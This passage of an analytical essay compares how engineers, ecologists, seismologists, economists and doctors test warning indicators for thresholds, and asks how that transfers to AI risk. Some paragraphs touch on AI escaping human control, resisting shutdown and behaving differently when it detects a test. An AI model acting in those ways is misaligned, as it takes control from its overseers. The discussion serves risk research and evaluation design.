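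This works when damping falls gradually. Engineers stopped a test of a KC-135 tanker in good time after watching its damping shrink. For an F-16 carrying certain external loads, a straight line through the damping measurements closely predicted the speed at which the aircraft began to oscillate. But damping often doesn't follow a straight line, and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Kehoe doubts that engineers can foresee a sudden drop between two test speeds. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* reports one case in which measurements at lower speeds predicted flutter and another in which no valid extrapolation was possible.

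Classical flutter sets in suddenly because of how a wing's bending and twisting vibrations interact. Their frequencies differ at low speed and get closer as airspeed rises. While the frequencies are far apart, damping can hold steady or increase. Once they nearly match, the two motions combine and draw energy from the air, and the damping of one of them drops sharply.

In 1964 the engineers Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed tracking a flutter margin, F, that takes the frequencies into account. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, gives the full formula. For light damping and well-separated frequencies, it reduces to roughly

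F ≈ (ω₂² − ω₁²)² × β₁β₂ / (β₁ + β₂)²

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the two frequencies, and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the vibrations decay. F reaches zero when either decay rate does, but it also shrinks as the frequencies converge. If the difference between the squared frequencies halves while the decay rates stay the same, F falls to a quarter of its earlier value even though a plot of damping stays flat.

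In data from a wind-tunnel model, NASA (1982) found that F changed almost linearly with dynamic pressure, which depends on air density and the square of airspeed. But a reliable prediction required accurate values for the frequency and damping of both vibrations.

Test flights had rarely come close to the flutter speed, so nobody knew how accurate such predictions were in real flight. Lind analysed a NASA programme that mounted a wing about half a metre long on a test fixture attached to the fuselage of an F-15 and flew it at higher and higher speeds until flutter destroyed it at about 460 knots. The damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots, three quarters of the flutter speed. The four methods that used flight data alone, including the flutter margin, gave scattered predictions and sometimes no valid speed until that point, then converged on the correct speed. A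 fifth method, which combined the data with a theoretical model of the wing, gave a reasonable, cautious estimate almost from the start but didn't become more accurate as the wing approached flutter.

Some of the early predictions failed because the test had barely excited the bending vibration. Flutter engineers had met this problem before. In a 1950s test, a crew jolted the tail with the rudder and saw no flutter, but small rockets later set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a light aircraft showed no flutter in its tests and then shook violently in rough weather, which disturbed it more than the tests had.

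### What the procedures share

Five conditions make these procedures work, though flutter testing meets some of them only partly.

| Condition | Reactor | Column | Flutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested theory | 1/M reaches zero when k = 1 | Deflections give a line with slope P* | Good for the flutter margin, weak for the shape of the damping curve |
| Measured driving condition | Fuel or rod position | Load | Airspeed and air density |
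| Small reversible steps | Operators can reinsert rods or drain water | Engineers can remove the load | The pilot can slow down |
| Stopping rule fixed in advance | Each step covers a set fraction of the predicted remainder | A maximum test load | A minimum damping or a top speed |
| Past crossings under controlled conditions | Every start-up | Many columns buckled in laboratories | Few |

The theory and the measured condition make it possible to predict the threshold. The small steps and the stopping rule limit the harm when a prediction is wrong, and past crossings show how far off predictions tend to be. Flutter engineers have the least dependable predictions, so they test a great deal. Clearing the basic F-14 fighter for its range of speeds and altitudes took 489 rounds of shaking.

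### How AI development compares

None of the five conditions fully holds for AI development, and the first doesn't hold at all. No tested theory identifies a quantity that must reach zero when people lose control of an AI system, or when a model becomes able to help a novice build a weapon. Developers can extrapolate a test score towards a level they have chosen, but they have to guess the shape of the curve. They also can't be sure that the score is closely related to the harm, and it may be more like the count from a detector that is too close to the source.

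The second condition partly holds. A developer knows how much computing power and data go into a training run, much as an operator knows how much fuel is in the core. But the system's capabilities also depend on later training, its tools and instructions, and how long it works on a problem. Some of these change after release, when the developer may not be measuring them.

AI developers can take small, reversible steps up to a point. During training, they can save a model at intervals, test each version and return to an earlier one, and some proposals would limit training to such steps. Developers can also release a model to a few customers first. But without a prediction of how far away the threshold is, nobody can say how small a step has to be. Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be undone. Reversal is also least certain after the threshold has been crossed, when it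 is most needed. A reactor slightly past critical still shuts down when the safety rods drop, but an AI system that has escaped human control might resist a shutdown.

The if-then commitments in developers' safety frameworks are a kind of stopping rule. They partly meet the fourth condition, but the companies that write them can also rewrite them. Measurement can also lag behind development. Anthropic's longer laboratory trial of biological risk finished after stronger models had become available. Reactor operators let each count settle before adding more fuel, and developers could likewise wait for each result before taking the next step. This wouldn't require a theory of AI, but developers would have to accept delays while competitors moved ahead.

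Whether the fifth condition holds depends on the threshold. AI models have passed many modest capability levels, so forecasters can check how well earlier scores predicted those crossings. Severe loss of control has no past cases, and nobody should want to create one. Researchers could look for an equivalent of NASA's small wing, perhaps by letting a limited AI system escape supervision inside a sealed simulation and checking which indicators predicted the escape. Lind cautions that even the test wing differed from a real aircraft wing because safety concerns had restricted its design, but the same well-understood physics applied to both. Nobody has yet shown that a staged loss of control resembles a real one that closely, and the resemblance would be weaker if the system could tell it was being tested.

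## Warning signs in a system's own fluctuations

Flight-test crews can shake a wing and watch how fast the vibration dies away. Researchers can't shake an ocean current, and few people would want them to disturb a lake that supplies drinking water. Since the early 2000s, ecologists and climate scientists have therefore tried to infer how fast such systems recover from disturbances by studying their small, natural random fluctuations.

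Researchers look for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as it nears a fold bifurcation or many other tipping points. When recovery is slow, much of the effect of one disturbance remains when the next arrives. Successive measurements therefore become more alike, and the effects accumulate, making the fluctuations larger.

### How slowing down shows in a record

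In the simplest model, random kicks of strength σ push the system away from its stable state, and it returns at the recovery rate λ. For measurements at intervals of Δt,

autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

variance = σ² / (2λ)

Autocorrelation here means the correlation between each measurement and the next. If λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the autocorrelation for measurements one time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.78, and the variance quadruples.

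A fourfold rise sounds easy to notice, but most of it comes late. At a fold, the remaining distance to the threshold is proportional to the square of λ, which gives these values:

| Distance covered | λ | Autocorrelation | Variance (relative to the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 94% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 4 |

Halfway to the threshold, the variance has grown by only about 40 percent, which is too little to detect reliably in a short record. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives the relative standard error of a variance estimated over a period T as about √(2/(λT)), where λ is the rate at which the system recovers from disturbances. If T is 50 times the initial recovery time (1/λ), the error is 20 percent at the start and 24 percent halfway,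 so the rise is about as large as the combined error of the two estimates. The error grows as the system slows because the system produces fewer independent fluctuations in the same time.

Variance also depends on σ, so stormier weather can raise it while λ stays the same. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ, but it takes longer to measure. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model of the Atlantic, at the point when 50 years of data are just enough to detect the rise in variance, detecting the rise in autocorrelation takes about 75 years of data.

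Researchers can observe the slowing directly in a laser, which starts to emit light once the power fed into it passes a threshold. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, held the power steady, briefly disturbed the laser's cavity and timed the response. Responses near the threshold varied so much that the team had to average over 100 disturbances, but the average was longest at the threshold, as theory predicts. Disturbances lasting 2.5 microseconds gave a warning below the threshold, but those lasting one microsecond did not. When the researchers raised the power quickly, the longest responses came after the threshold. The predicted peak was 1.6 percent past the threshold for the slowest of three ramps and 6.4 percent past it for the fastest, and the measurements partly agreed. A peak after the threshold comes too late to be a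 warning, so the method works only if conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery.

### From measurements to a warning

A typical analysis starts by removing the long-term trend and any seasonal cycle to leave only the fluctuations. The analyst then slides a window along the record, often half as long as the record itself, and computes the variance and autocorrelation at each position. Kendall's τ is the statistic usually used to summarise any trend in these values. It compares every pair of window positions, and equals 1 if the later value is always higher and −1 if it is always lower. A value near 0 indicates no trend.

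Each step of the analysis can create a signal or erase one. Removing too little of the trend leaves a remainder that looks like slow fluctuation, while removing too much takes the real slow fluctuations with it. Filling gaps by interpolation adds values that resemble their neighbours, which raises the autocorrelation.

It is also hard to say when a value of τ is surprising. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, note that the standard significance test treats the windows as independent, although neighbouring windows share most of their data. Given enough measurements, that test finds a significant trend in any record. Shuffling the measurements to see what chance would produce doesn't help, because it destroys the autocorrelation that even a stable system has. In one of their simulations, autocorrelation rose with a τ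 of 0.7 although the system was stable throughout.

### False alarms in a best case

To find out how often such accidents happen, Boettiger and Hastings took three records that led up to a collapse or shift: a simulated population in worsening conditions, a laboratory population of water fleas heading for a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record from before a past glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, and simulated 500 new records from each model. They could then set the alarm level to catch 90 percent of the simulated systems approaching a fold and count how many of the simulated stable systems also set it off.

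| Record | Measurements | False alarms, rising variance | False alarms, comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% |

For the ice core, rising variance was no better than chance, because an alarm that went off at random nine times in ten would also catch 90 percent of the real cases, with a 90 percent false alarm rate. At a stricter alarm level that held false alarms to 5 percent, rising variance caught only 25 percent of the approaching collapses in the simulated population and about 5 percent in each of the other two records.

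The last column gives the results when the analyst drops the trend statistic and compares directly how well the two models fit a record. This did far better on the long ice-core record and somewhat worse on the simulated population. The 0 percent shows that 121 measurements are enough to tell these two models apart, but not that the glaciation began at a fold, because both models could be wrong.

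All these figures come from a best case, because the simulated systems were exactly the type that the indicators are designed to detect. Other systems can behave differently. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which the variance of a prey population falls as growing predation pushes it towards collapse, so a manager waiting for variance to rise would be reassured as collapse approached. In another model, the signal appears only among juveniles, and only if random disturbances affect juveniles alone.

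### The prosecutor's fallacy

Many early tests of these indicators used historical records that were known to end in an abrupt shift. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to a mistake in a 1960s Californian criminal case. An expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But a small chance that an innocent person matches doesn't imply a small chance that a matching person is innocent, because several people in a city of millions might match.

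The corresponding mistake with warning signals is to look only at systems that collapsed, find rising variance, and conclude that worsening conditions were pushing them towards a threshold. Some systems collapse by chance while conditions stay constant. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept all conditions fixed, so no threshold was approaching, and ran the simulation until chance had produced 266 collapses. Variance and autocorrelation still tended to rise more before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

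This happens because a population can cross the critical size by chance only through a run of steps toward it. Such a run makes successive measurements similar and takes them far from the average, which looks like critical slowing down in the statistics.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the warning was wrong even though these populations did collapse, because when a forecaster would have given it, the population was still likely to recover. This seems mostly right, although a population that has fallen far below its usual size is presumably in more danger than usual. In any case, the signal would mislead a manager about the cause, because no condition has worsened and so there is none to reverse.

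Comparing models was less prone to this mistake, and it did not detect a drift towards a fold in any of the 266 cases. The surer remedy is to include systems that did not collapse, as the next three studies do.

### Lakes and beehives

The best-known success is a whole-lake experiment, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011). The lake was full of small fish that eat plankton, and it held 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat those fish. The researchers added 42 more bass in 2008 and 2009. The bass bred, and by late summer 2009 there were about 1,300 young. The small fish hid and then dwindled. By mid-August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass already dominated, which the researchers had left alone for comparison.

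The researchers tracked chlorophyll, a measure of algae, and computed the indicators over 28-day windows. In 2009 and the first half of 2010, variance in the altered lake was at times far higher than in its neighbour, and recovery from small disturbances slowed almost to nothing. These signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, but after the food web had begun to reorganise. The experiment didn't test whether the shift was still reversible at that point.

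According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter regarded the result as a validated warning system, though one that needs intense and continuous monitoring. "Validated" seems too strong. The comparison lake makes a regional cause such as weather unlikely, but two lakes, only one of which changed, are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The team also says it designed the experiment to make detection as easy as possible.

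O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the indicators on ordinary monitoring data from nine lakes. They first looked for tipping points in each lake's plant and animal plankton communities, using signs such as a sudden jump, two separate clusters of values, and different states under the same conditions. Only 4 of the 18 communities qualified, and they call even these classifications a best guess. That left 44 time series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not.

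For each method, the researchers chose the way of removing trends and seasonal patterns that worked best on the lakes that tipped, which favored the indicators. Even so, most indicators did no better than chance. The best method combined several species and classified 71 percent of the yearly series correctly, with an uncertainty range of 47 to 87 percent. The classic sliding window, applied to one species at a time, classified only 29 percent of the yearly series correctly.

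A neural network trained to recognise coming transitions performed worse than its detection rate alone suggests. On monthly data, it flagged 92 percent of the series that tipped, but also 80 percent of those that didn't. A version trained on rescaled data missed most of the series that tipped, flagging 12 percent of them and 23 percent of those that didn't.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be partly because most of these lakes have no tipping point for the indicators to detect. But the signals can fail to predict anything even where they should exist in theory. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied the collapse of honey bee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. In three models of a colony, the population shrinks to zero as more foragers die, and recovery slows along the way. In a 10,000-day simulation, the signals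 became statistically significant after about 1,600 days, but in a one-year simulated record they never became reliably significant, however often the researchers sampled it.

The team then analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had infestations of parasitic mites and collapsed. The other five received treatment and survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing hives, as theory predicts, but they also rose in the surviving hives.

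Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by how well its trend separated the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38, respectively. Average temperature, which can be used without a theory of tipping points, scored highest on both, with 0.57 and 0.66.

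Even the average temperature was a poor warning sign. The researchers picked the trend level that best separated the two groups, then looked for the first date on which each hive passed that level and stayed past it for at least five days. With the 20-minute readings, all ten hives passed it, including the five that survived. Every hive cools in autumn, so a falling temperature does little to distinguish a dying colony from one that will survive. Ten hives are too few for the exact scores to mean much, but in other fields too, an indicator can rise before a collapse, as theory says it should, and still not help anyone predict it.

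### The dispute over dating an Atlantic collapse

There is no comparison ocean for the Atlantic overturning circulation, and instruments have monitored its flow continuously only since 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore used sea surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy for the flow. They subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming, whereas an earlier study had subtracted it once.

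Variance and autocorrelation had both risen in the resulting record. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted a model in which the circulation approaches a fold at a steady rate, then extrapolated it to estimate when the circulation would reach the threshold. They estimated, with 95 percent confidence, that the collapse would occur between 2037 and 2109 if emissions continue on their current path.

That confidence is justified only if the model is right. Some evidence supports it, since several climate models show the circulation weakening along the curve that a fold would produce. But *Predicting tipping points* (2026) says it isn't clear whether simulated collapses are true shifts between two stable states or temporary responses. If they are temporary, the fitted date may not correspond to a real tipping point.

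Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) made the most direct challenge in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, arguing that the date of a tipping point can't be estimated reliably even if one is approaching. Besides the modelling assumptions, they worry about the data, because the coverage of the ocean has changed over time and the compilers of the records had to fill gaps. An average over many readings fluctuates less than an average over a few, and filled-in values are smoother than real ones, so changes in coverage and gap-filling can both alter the variance of the record even if the ocean stays the same.

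Experiments with climate models suggest that the record is also too short. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. In another model, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the result depended on which period before the collapse they analysed. They propose monitoring a physical quantity instead, the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and conclude from it that the circulation is on its way to tipping.

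It is still unclear whether the Atlantic overturning circulation is approaching a tipping point. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the warning indicators are compatible with one, but that recent work has also found mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation. None of the climate models in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed an abrupt collapse this century, though the panel was less confident than before that one would not occur.

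Ben-Yami and colleagues have the stronger argument about the date, but it is not evidence that the circulation is safe. Niklas Boers, one of the team, sees the uncertainty as a reason for more caution, because the probability of tipping still rises with every tenth of a degree of warming.

### Whether the method transfers to AI

Loss of control over AI has no detailed model, so a warning signal that works without one would be especially useful. Critical slowing down needs no such model, but it does require a single system that stays near a stable state, repeated disturbances from which that system recovers, and a long record of the system under slowly changing conditions. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review of the field, lists long, detailed and unbroken time series among the requirements of these early-warning methods, and says that many climate records fall short.

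The usual data on AI capabilities fall much further short. They consist of test scores for a few dozen models, and each new point is a different model. Scores rise because developers build better models. They don't fluctuate around a stable value and return to it, so there is no recovery rate that could slow.

An analyst could still subtract the trend and might find that the variance of what is left is rising, but this can happen without a tipping point. On a 100-question test, the score of a model that answers 1 percent of questions correctly on average will vary by about 1 point from one such test to another through luck alone, while the score of a model that averages 50 percent will vary by about 5 points. The variance due to luck therefore grows about 25-fold as scores climb from 1 to 50 percent. Autocorrelation can mislead in a similar way, because models that a developer builds on the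 same base will have similar scores.

The small number of models is also a problem. With 30 models, an analyst could compare the first 15 with the last 15. Even if the deviations from the trend were independent and followed a bell curve, the variance in the later group would have to be about two and a half times that in the earlier group before the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the threshold were a fold, the system would by then have covered more than four fifths of the distance to it.

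Measuring many units at once could sometimes replace a long record. In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) simulated networks of interacting units, such as species that depend on each other, and computed the variance across all units at one moment. The raw variance often fell as the tipping point approached, because units differ for reasons unrelated to tipping. When the researchers first subtracted each unit's baseline, meaning its value when the system was far from the threshold, the variance rose fairly consistently, even when they observed only a fifth of the units.

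A few dozen separately trained AI models are not a network of this kind, because they barely interact and have no shared stable state. Thousands of AI agents working together in one company would be closer. Their operator could record how each agent normally behaves and watch whether the differences grow. But the operator would have to identify a period when the whole group was far from a tipping point. So far, the method has worked only in simulations with tipping points built into their equations.

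Human oversight of AI is a more promising place to look for slowing down. Take-up of new work can be compared with capacity in, for example, a team that can review 100 AI decisions a day. If 80 arrive each day, the team clears a backlog of 100 in 5 days. At 95 a day it takes 20 days, at 99 it takes 100, and at 100 the backlog never clears. This system has a stable state, a measurable recovery time and a threshold with a clear cause.

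A manager who knows both numbers can compare the 95 with the 100 directly, much as a beekeeper does better with the average temperature than with its variance. Recovery time would be more useful where nobody knows the team's real capacity, for instance because the decisions are getting harder to check. Even then it could be falsely reassuring, because tired reviewers may start approving decisions without reading them, which would clear the backlog faster.

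## How other fields test a warning indicator

In the beehive study, the indicators often rose before a colony collapsed, but they also rose in hives that survived. Seismologists, economists and doctors have had similar trouble with their warning signs. They have many more events to learn from and have developed stricter tests.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, only one warning in twelve was real, although the indicator had 90 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms. For any base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

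share of warnings that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The rule is easier to remember in odds. A warning multiplies the odds of the event by d/f. In the example, d/f is 9, so a warning turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 percent.

Better detection would hardly help. Even if the indicator caught every event, only 9 percent of its warnings would be right. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise that share to 15 percent, but the rate would have to fall below 1 percent for half the warnings to be right.

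The user of an indicator can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter alarm level, at the price of missing more events. Here are some invented figures for one indicator, again with a base rate of 1 percent:

| Alarm level | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 1% | 29% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Lax | 98% | 40% | 2% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an indicator's detection rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible alarm level. For a useless indicator, the two rates are always equal, so the curve is a straight diagonal. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen case that leads to the event has a higher reading than a randomly chosen case that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area doesn't depend on the base rate, so an indicator can have a large area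 and still give mostly false warnings when the event is rare.

Warnings can be worth having even if most of them are false. If acting on a warning causes a loss of 1 and averts a loss of 50 when the warning is right, people should act on warnings that are right 8 percent of the time. They should not relax the threshold to the lax level, because only about one in 370 of the extra warnings would be right.

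### Earthquakes: forecasts lodged in advance

In the 1990s, seismologists argued over whether anyone could predict individual earthquakes. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, describe how a seven-week debate in *Nature* in 1999 moved the field towards the more useful question of how much better than chance a forecast is.

Today's method of testing earthquake forecasts began in California. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes the first contest, in which teams divided the state, the period and the range of magnitudes into boxes and stated how many earthquakes they expected in each. The forecasts covered 2006 to 2011. The teams could use only data from before 2006, so they could not tune their models to the earthquakes they were forecasting, which largely removes the worry about overfitting.

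That contest grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which runs such tests around the world. When it started one in Italy in August 2009, researchers submitted eighteen five-year and ten-year forecasts to a testing centre at ETH Zurich, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010). For next-day forecasts in California, CSEP itself ran 25 fully automated models from nine research groups (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025), so the modellers could not adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome.

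As a short cut, many researchers test a new model on old data, using only data from before each forecast date. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) calls this pseudo-prospective testing and warns that it can be biased, because modellers may know what happened next and let this influence their choices.

To compare two forecasts, A and B, that expect the same total number of earthquakes, the scorer looks up the rate λ that each gave for the time and place of every earthquake that occurred:

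information gain per earthquake = average of ln(λ_A / λ_B)

If A forecast twice as many earthquakes as B in the box where one occurred, A gains 0.69. If A forecast only a hundredth as many, it loses 4.6, which cancels the gains from six of those successes. A forecaster therefore can't score well by making bold claims that are only occasionally right.

The result depends heavily on the choice of B. The easiest reference to beat is a Poisson process, in which earthquakes occur at random at a constant average rate. Real earthquakes cluster, so someone who announces after every large earthquake that more will follow nearby will usually be right. A harder reference is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which already includes this clustering:

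λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is a constant background rate, κ(mᵢ) is the number of aftershocks to expect from a past earthquake of magnitude mᵢ, and g describes how they die out over time. Anyone who claims to have found a new precursor should show that adding it improves this formula's forecasts. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of 1-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* compares models with an early version of ETAS on nearly 600 earthquakes.

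Simple forecasting models have been hard to beat. The most informative forecast in the first Californian contest mainly smoothed out the map of past earthquakes, including small ones. Researchers later built combinations of models that beat it on past data, but in a prospective test none was significantly better. Next-day forecasting has made some progress. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model improved on older ones in most periods, though during swarms of earthquakes it did no better than some of them, or did worse. The comparison may favour the newer model, because its forecasts came after the earthquakes, whereas CSEP had produced the older models' forecasts beforehand.

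### Financial crises: indicators after publication

The best-known warning system in economics is the signals approach, which Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed in the 1990s in *Leading indicators of currency crises*. They tracked quantities such as exports and bank deposits, and counted a signal whenever one of them passed a set level. They classed a signal as good if a currency crisis followed within 24 months and false otherwise.

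*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) explains that Kaminsky and her co-authors chose, for each indicator, the level with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. This ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate, the inverse of d/f. When Berg and Pattillo recalculated the ratios on data up to April 1995, which included about 70 crises, an overvalued exchange rate had a ratio of 0.25, so its signals multiplied the odds of a crisis by four. Falling bank deposits had a ratio of 1.63 and signalled more often in calm periods than before crises. Eight of the fifteen original indicators were informative, compared with twelve in the original study, which used different countries and years.

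Berg and Pattillo then asked how useful the system would have been in late 1996, just before the Asian financial crisis. The system combines its signals into a probability of crisis. They tested two alarm levels for that probability on 460 monthly readings, 27 percent of which came within two years before a crisis.

| Alarm when the probability exceeds | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Warnings that were right |
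|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 15% | 37% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.3% | 83% |

At the lower level, a crisis followed 37 percent of the alarms and 24 percent of the months without an alarm. The system did better than guessing, but most of its alarms were false and it missed three quarters of the pre-crisis months. Two other models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful warnings.

The table also shows how a single summary number can mislead. The noise-to-signal ratio is about 0.6 at the lower alarm level and 0.07 at the higher one, which makes the higher level look far better, but it missed 117 of 122 pre-crisis months. The share of correct readings can mislead too. A modified version of the system never raised an alarm at the 50 percent level and was still right 73 percent of the time, because most months were calm.

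Later results were also mixed. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2004), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, reported on several models that staff at the International Monetary Fund had tracked since 1999. One long-range model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while two short-range models from the private sector did poorly. Arduini, De Arcangelis and Del Bello (2011), in *Currency Crises During the Great Recession*, extended the original data to 37 countries and found that the indicators failed to forecast the currency crises of 2007–2009 and did worse than in the Asian crisis. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested more than sixty possible causes and, even with hindsight, could not link most of the commonly cited ones to which countries the crisis hit.

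More flexible methods have not solved the problem. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Systemic Banking Crises*, compared machine learning with logit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Machine learning often fitted past banking crises very closely, but logit was better at predicting crises left out of the fitting data. Beutel and his co-authors still concluded that conventional models could have predicted many crises, chiefly from rapid growth in credit and asset prices and from external imbalances.

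Economists also face a difficulty that seismologists don't, because publishing a forecast can change whether the predicted event happens. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments and lenders may respond to a warning and avert the crisis. The scorer then records a false alarm, even though the warning helped prevent the crisis. A warning can also cause a crisis if investors all watch the same indicator and pull their money out when it moves.

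### Medicine: when improving the indicator kills patients

Medical researchers test a risk score on patients whose records weren't used to build it, preferably at other hospitals. Splitting one hospital's records at random is a weaker test, because both halves reflect the same medical practices. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried about a patient. A score that treats having had the blood test as a danger sign will work on that hospital's other patients but fail at a hospital that tests everyone.

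Even a score that predicts well everywhere may be a bad target for treatment. In the late 1960s, hospitals began to monitor heart patients continuously, and doctors noticed extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Among survivors of a heart attack, these beats are a risk factor for sudden death. Doctors treated the beats for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*.

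The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the researchers first gave patients one of three drugs and kept those whose extra beats it suppressed, about three quarters. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. The treatment had therefore already worked, as judged by the indicator, for everyone who entered the main trial.

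The researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch. Most of the deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Extra beats were a substitute outcome, something researchers measure because it is quicker or easier to observe than the outcome they care about. The trial showed that a drug can improve such a measure while patients get worse, even when the measure is a good predictor, because the drug may also affect survival in other ways. The same could happen if AI developers trained a model until a worrying test score fell.

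*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result too broadly, extending it to people with heart conditions the trial had not included.

### Five standards and the events they need

These fields suggest five standards of evidence, from weak to strong. The event counts are rough and depend on the assumptions listed after the table.

| Standard | Independent events needed |
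|---|---|
| The indicator fits past cases | About 10, if researchers tried 60 indicators |
| It predicts cases held out from its design | 29 without a miss, to show a detection rate above 90% |
| It predicts future cases, with the forecast registered in advance | The same 29, all after registration |
| It beats a simple rival on such cases | About 60, if the two catch 90% and 80% |
| Changing the indicator changes the outcome | About 65 in a randomised trial, if the change halves the risk |

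When there are few past crises and many candidate indicators, some indicators are likely to match the record by luck. Suppose that sixty useless indicators each have an even chance of rising before any given crisis. With three past crises, seven or eight of the sixty will, on average, have risen before all three. With ten crises, there is only about a 6 percent chance that even one will have risen before all of them.

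Testing on held-out cases removes most of this luck, but a short run of successes is still weak evidence that an indicator rarely misses. An indicator that detects only 90 percent of events would catch 10 in a row about a third of the time, and 29 in a row less than 5 percent of the time. It takes fewer events to show that an indicator is better than chance. If its alarm is on for a tenth of the time, it has a 1 percent chance of catching two events out of two by luck.

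Registering the forecast doesn't change the number of events needed, but the researchers have to wait for them to happen. Waiting for 29 events that happen once a decade would take almost three centuries. This is one reason seismologists test their models on moderate earthquakes.

When a new indicator is compared with a rival, only the events that one catches and the other misses count. Suppose the rival misses one event in five, and the new indicator catches half of those plus everything the rival catches. Their results then differ on one event in ten. To be significantly better at the usual 5 percent level, the new indicator must catch at least six events that the rival misses and miss none that the rival catches, which takes about 60 events in total. The two must also have similar false-alarm rates, or the one that warns more often gets an unfair advantage.

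A trial with 65 events has an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the risk. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 380 events. This last standard matters most to people who want to use the indicator as a target. Someone who only wants a warning doesn't need it, since a barometer can warn of a storm even though moving its needle would not stop one.

All these numbers refer to independent events, and researchers often have fewer of those than they appear to. The test of the signals approach used 460 monthly readings from 23 countries, and several of the crises were part of the same Asian crisis. For judging how the system would do in the next global upheaval, those readings are closer to one event than to 460.

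### When the event has never happened

One objection is that no warning indicator for an unprecedented catastrophe can meet any of these standards, because there are no past cases to fit it to and waiting for 29 future ones would be absurd. Anyone who insisted on such evidence would have to ignore every warning until it was too late.

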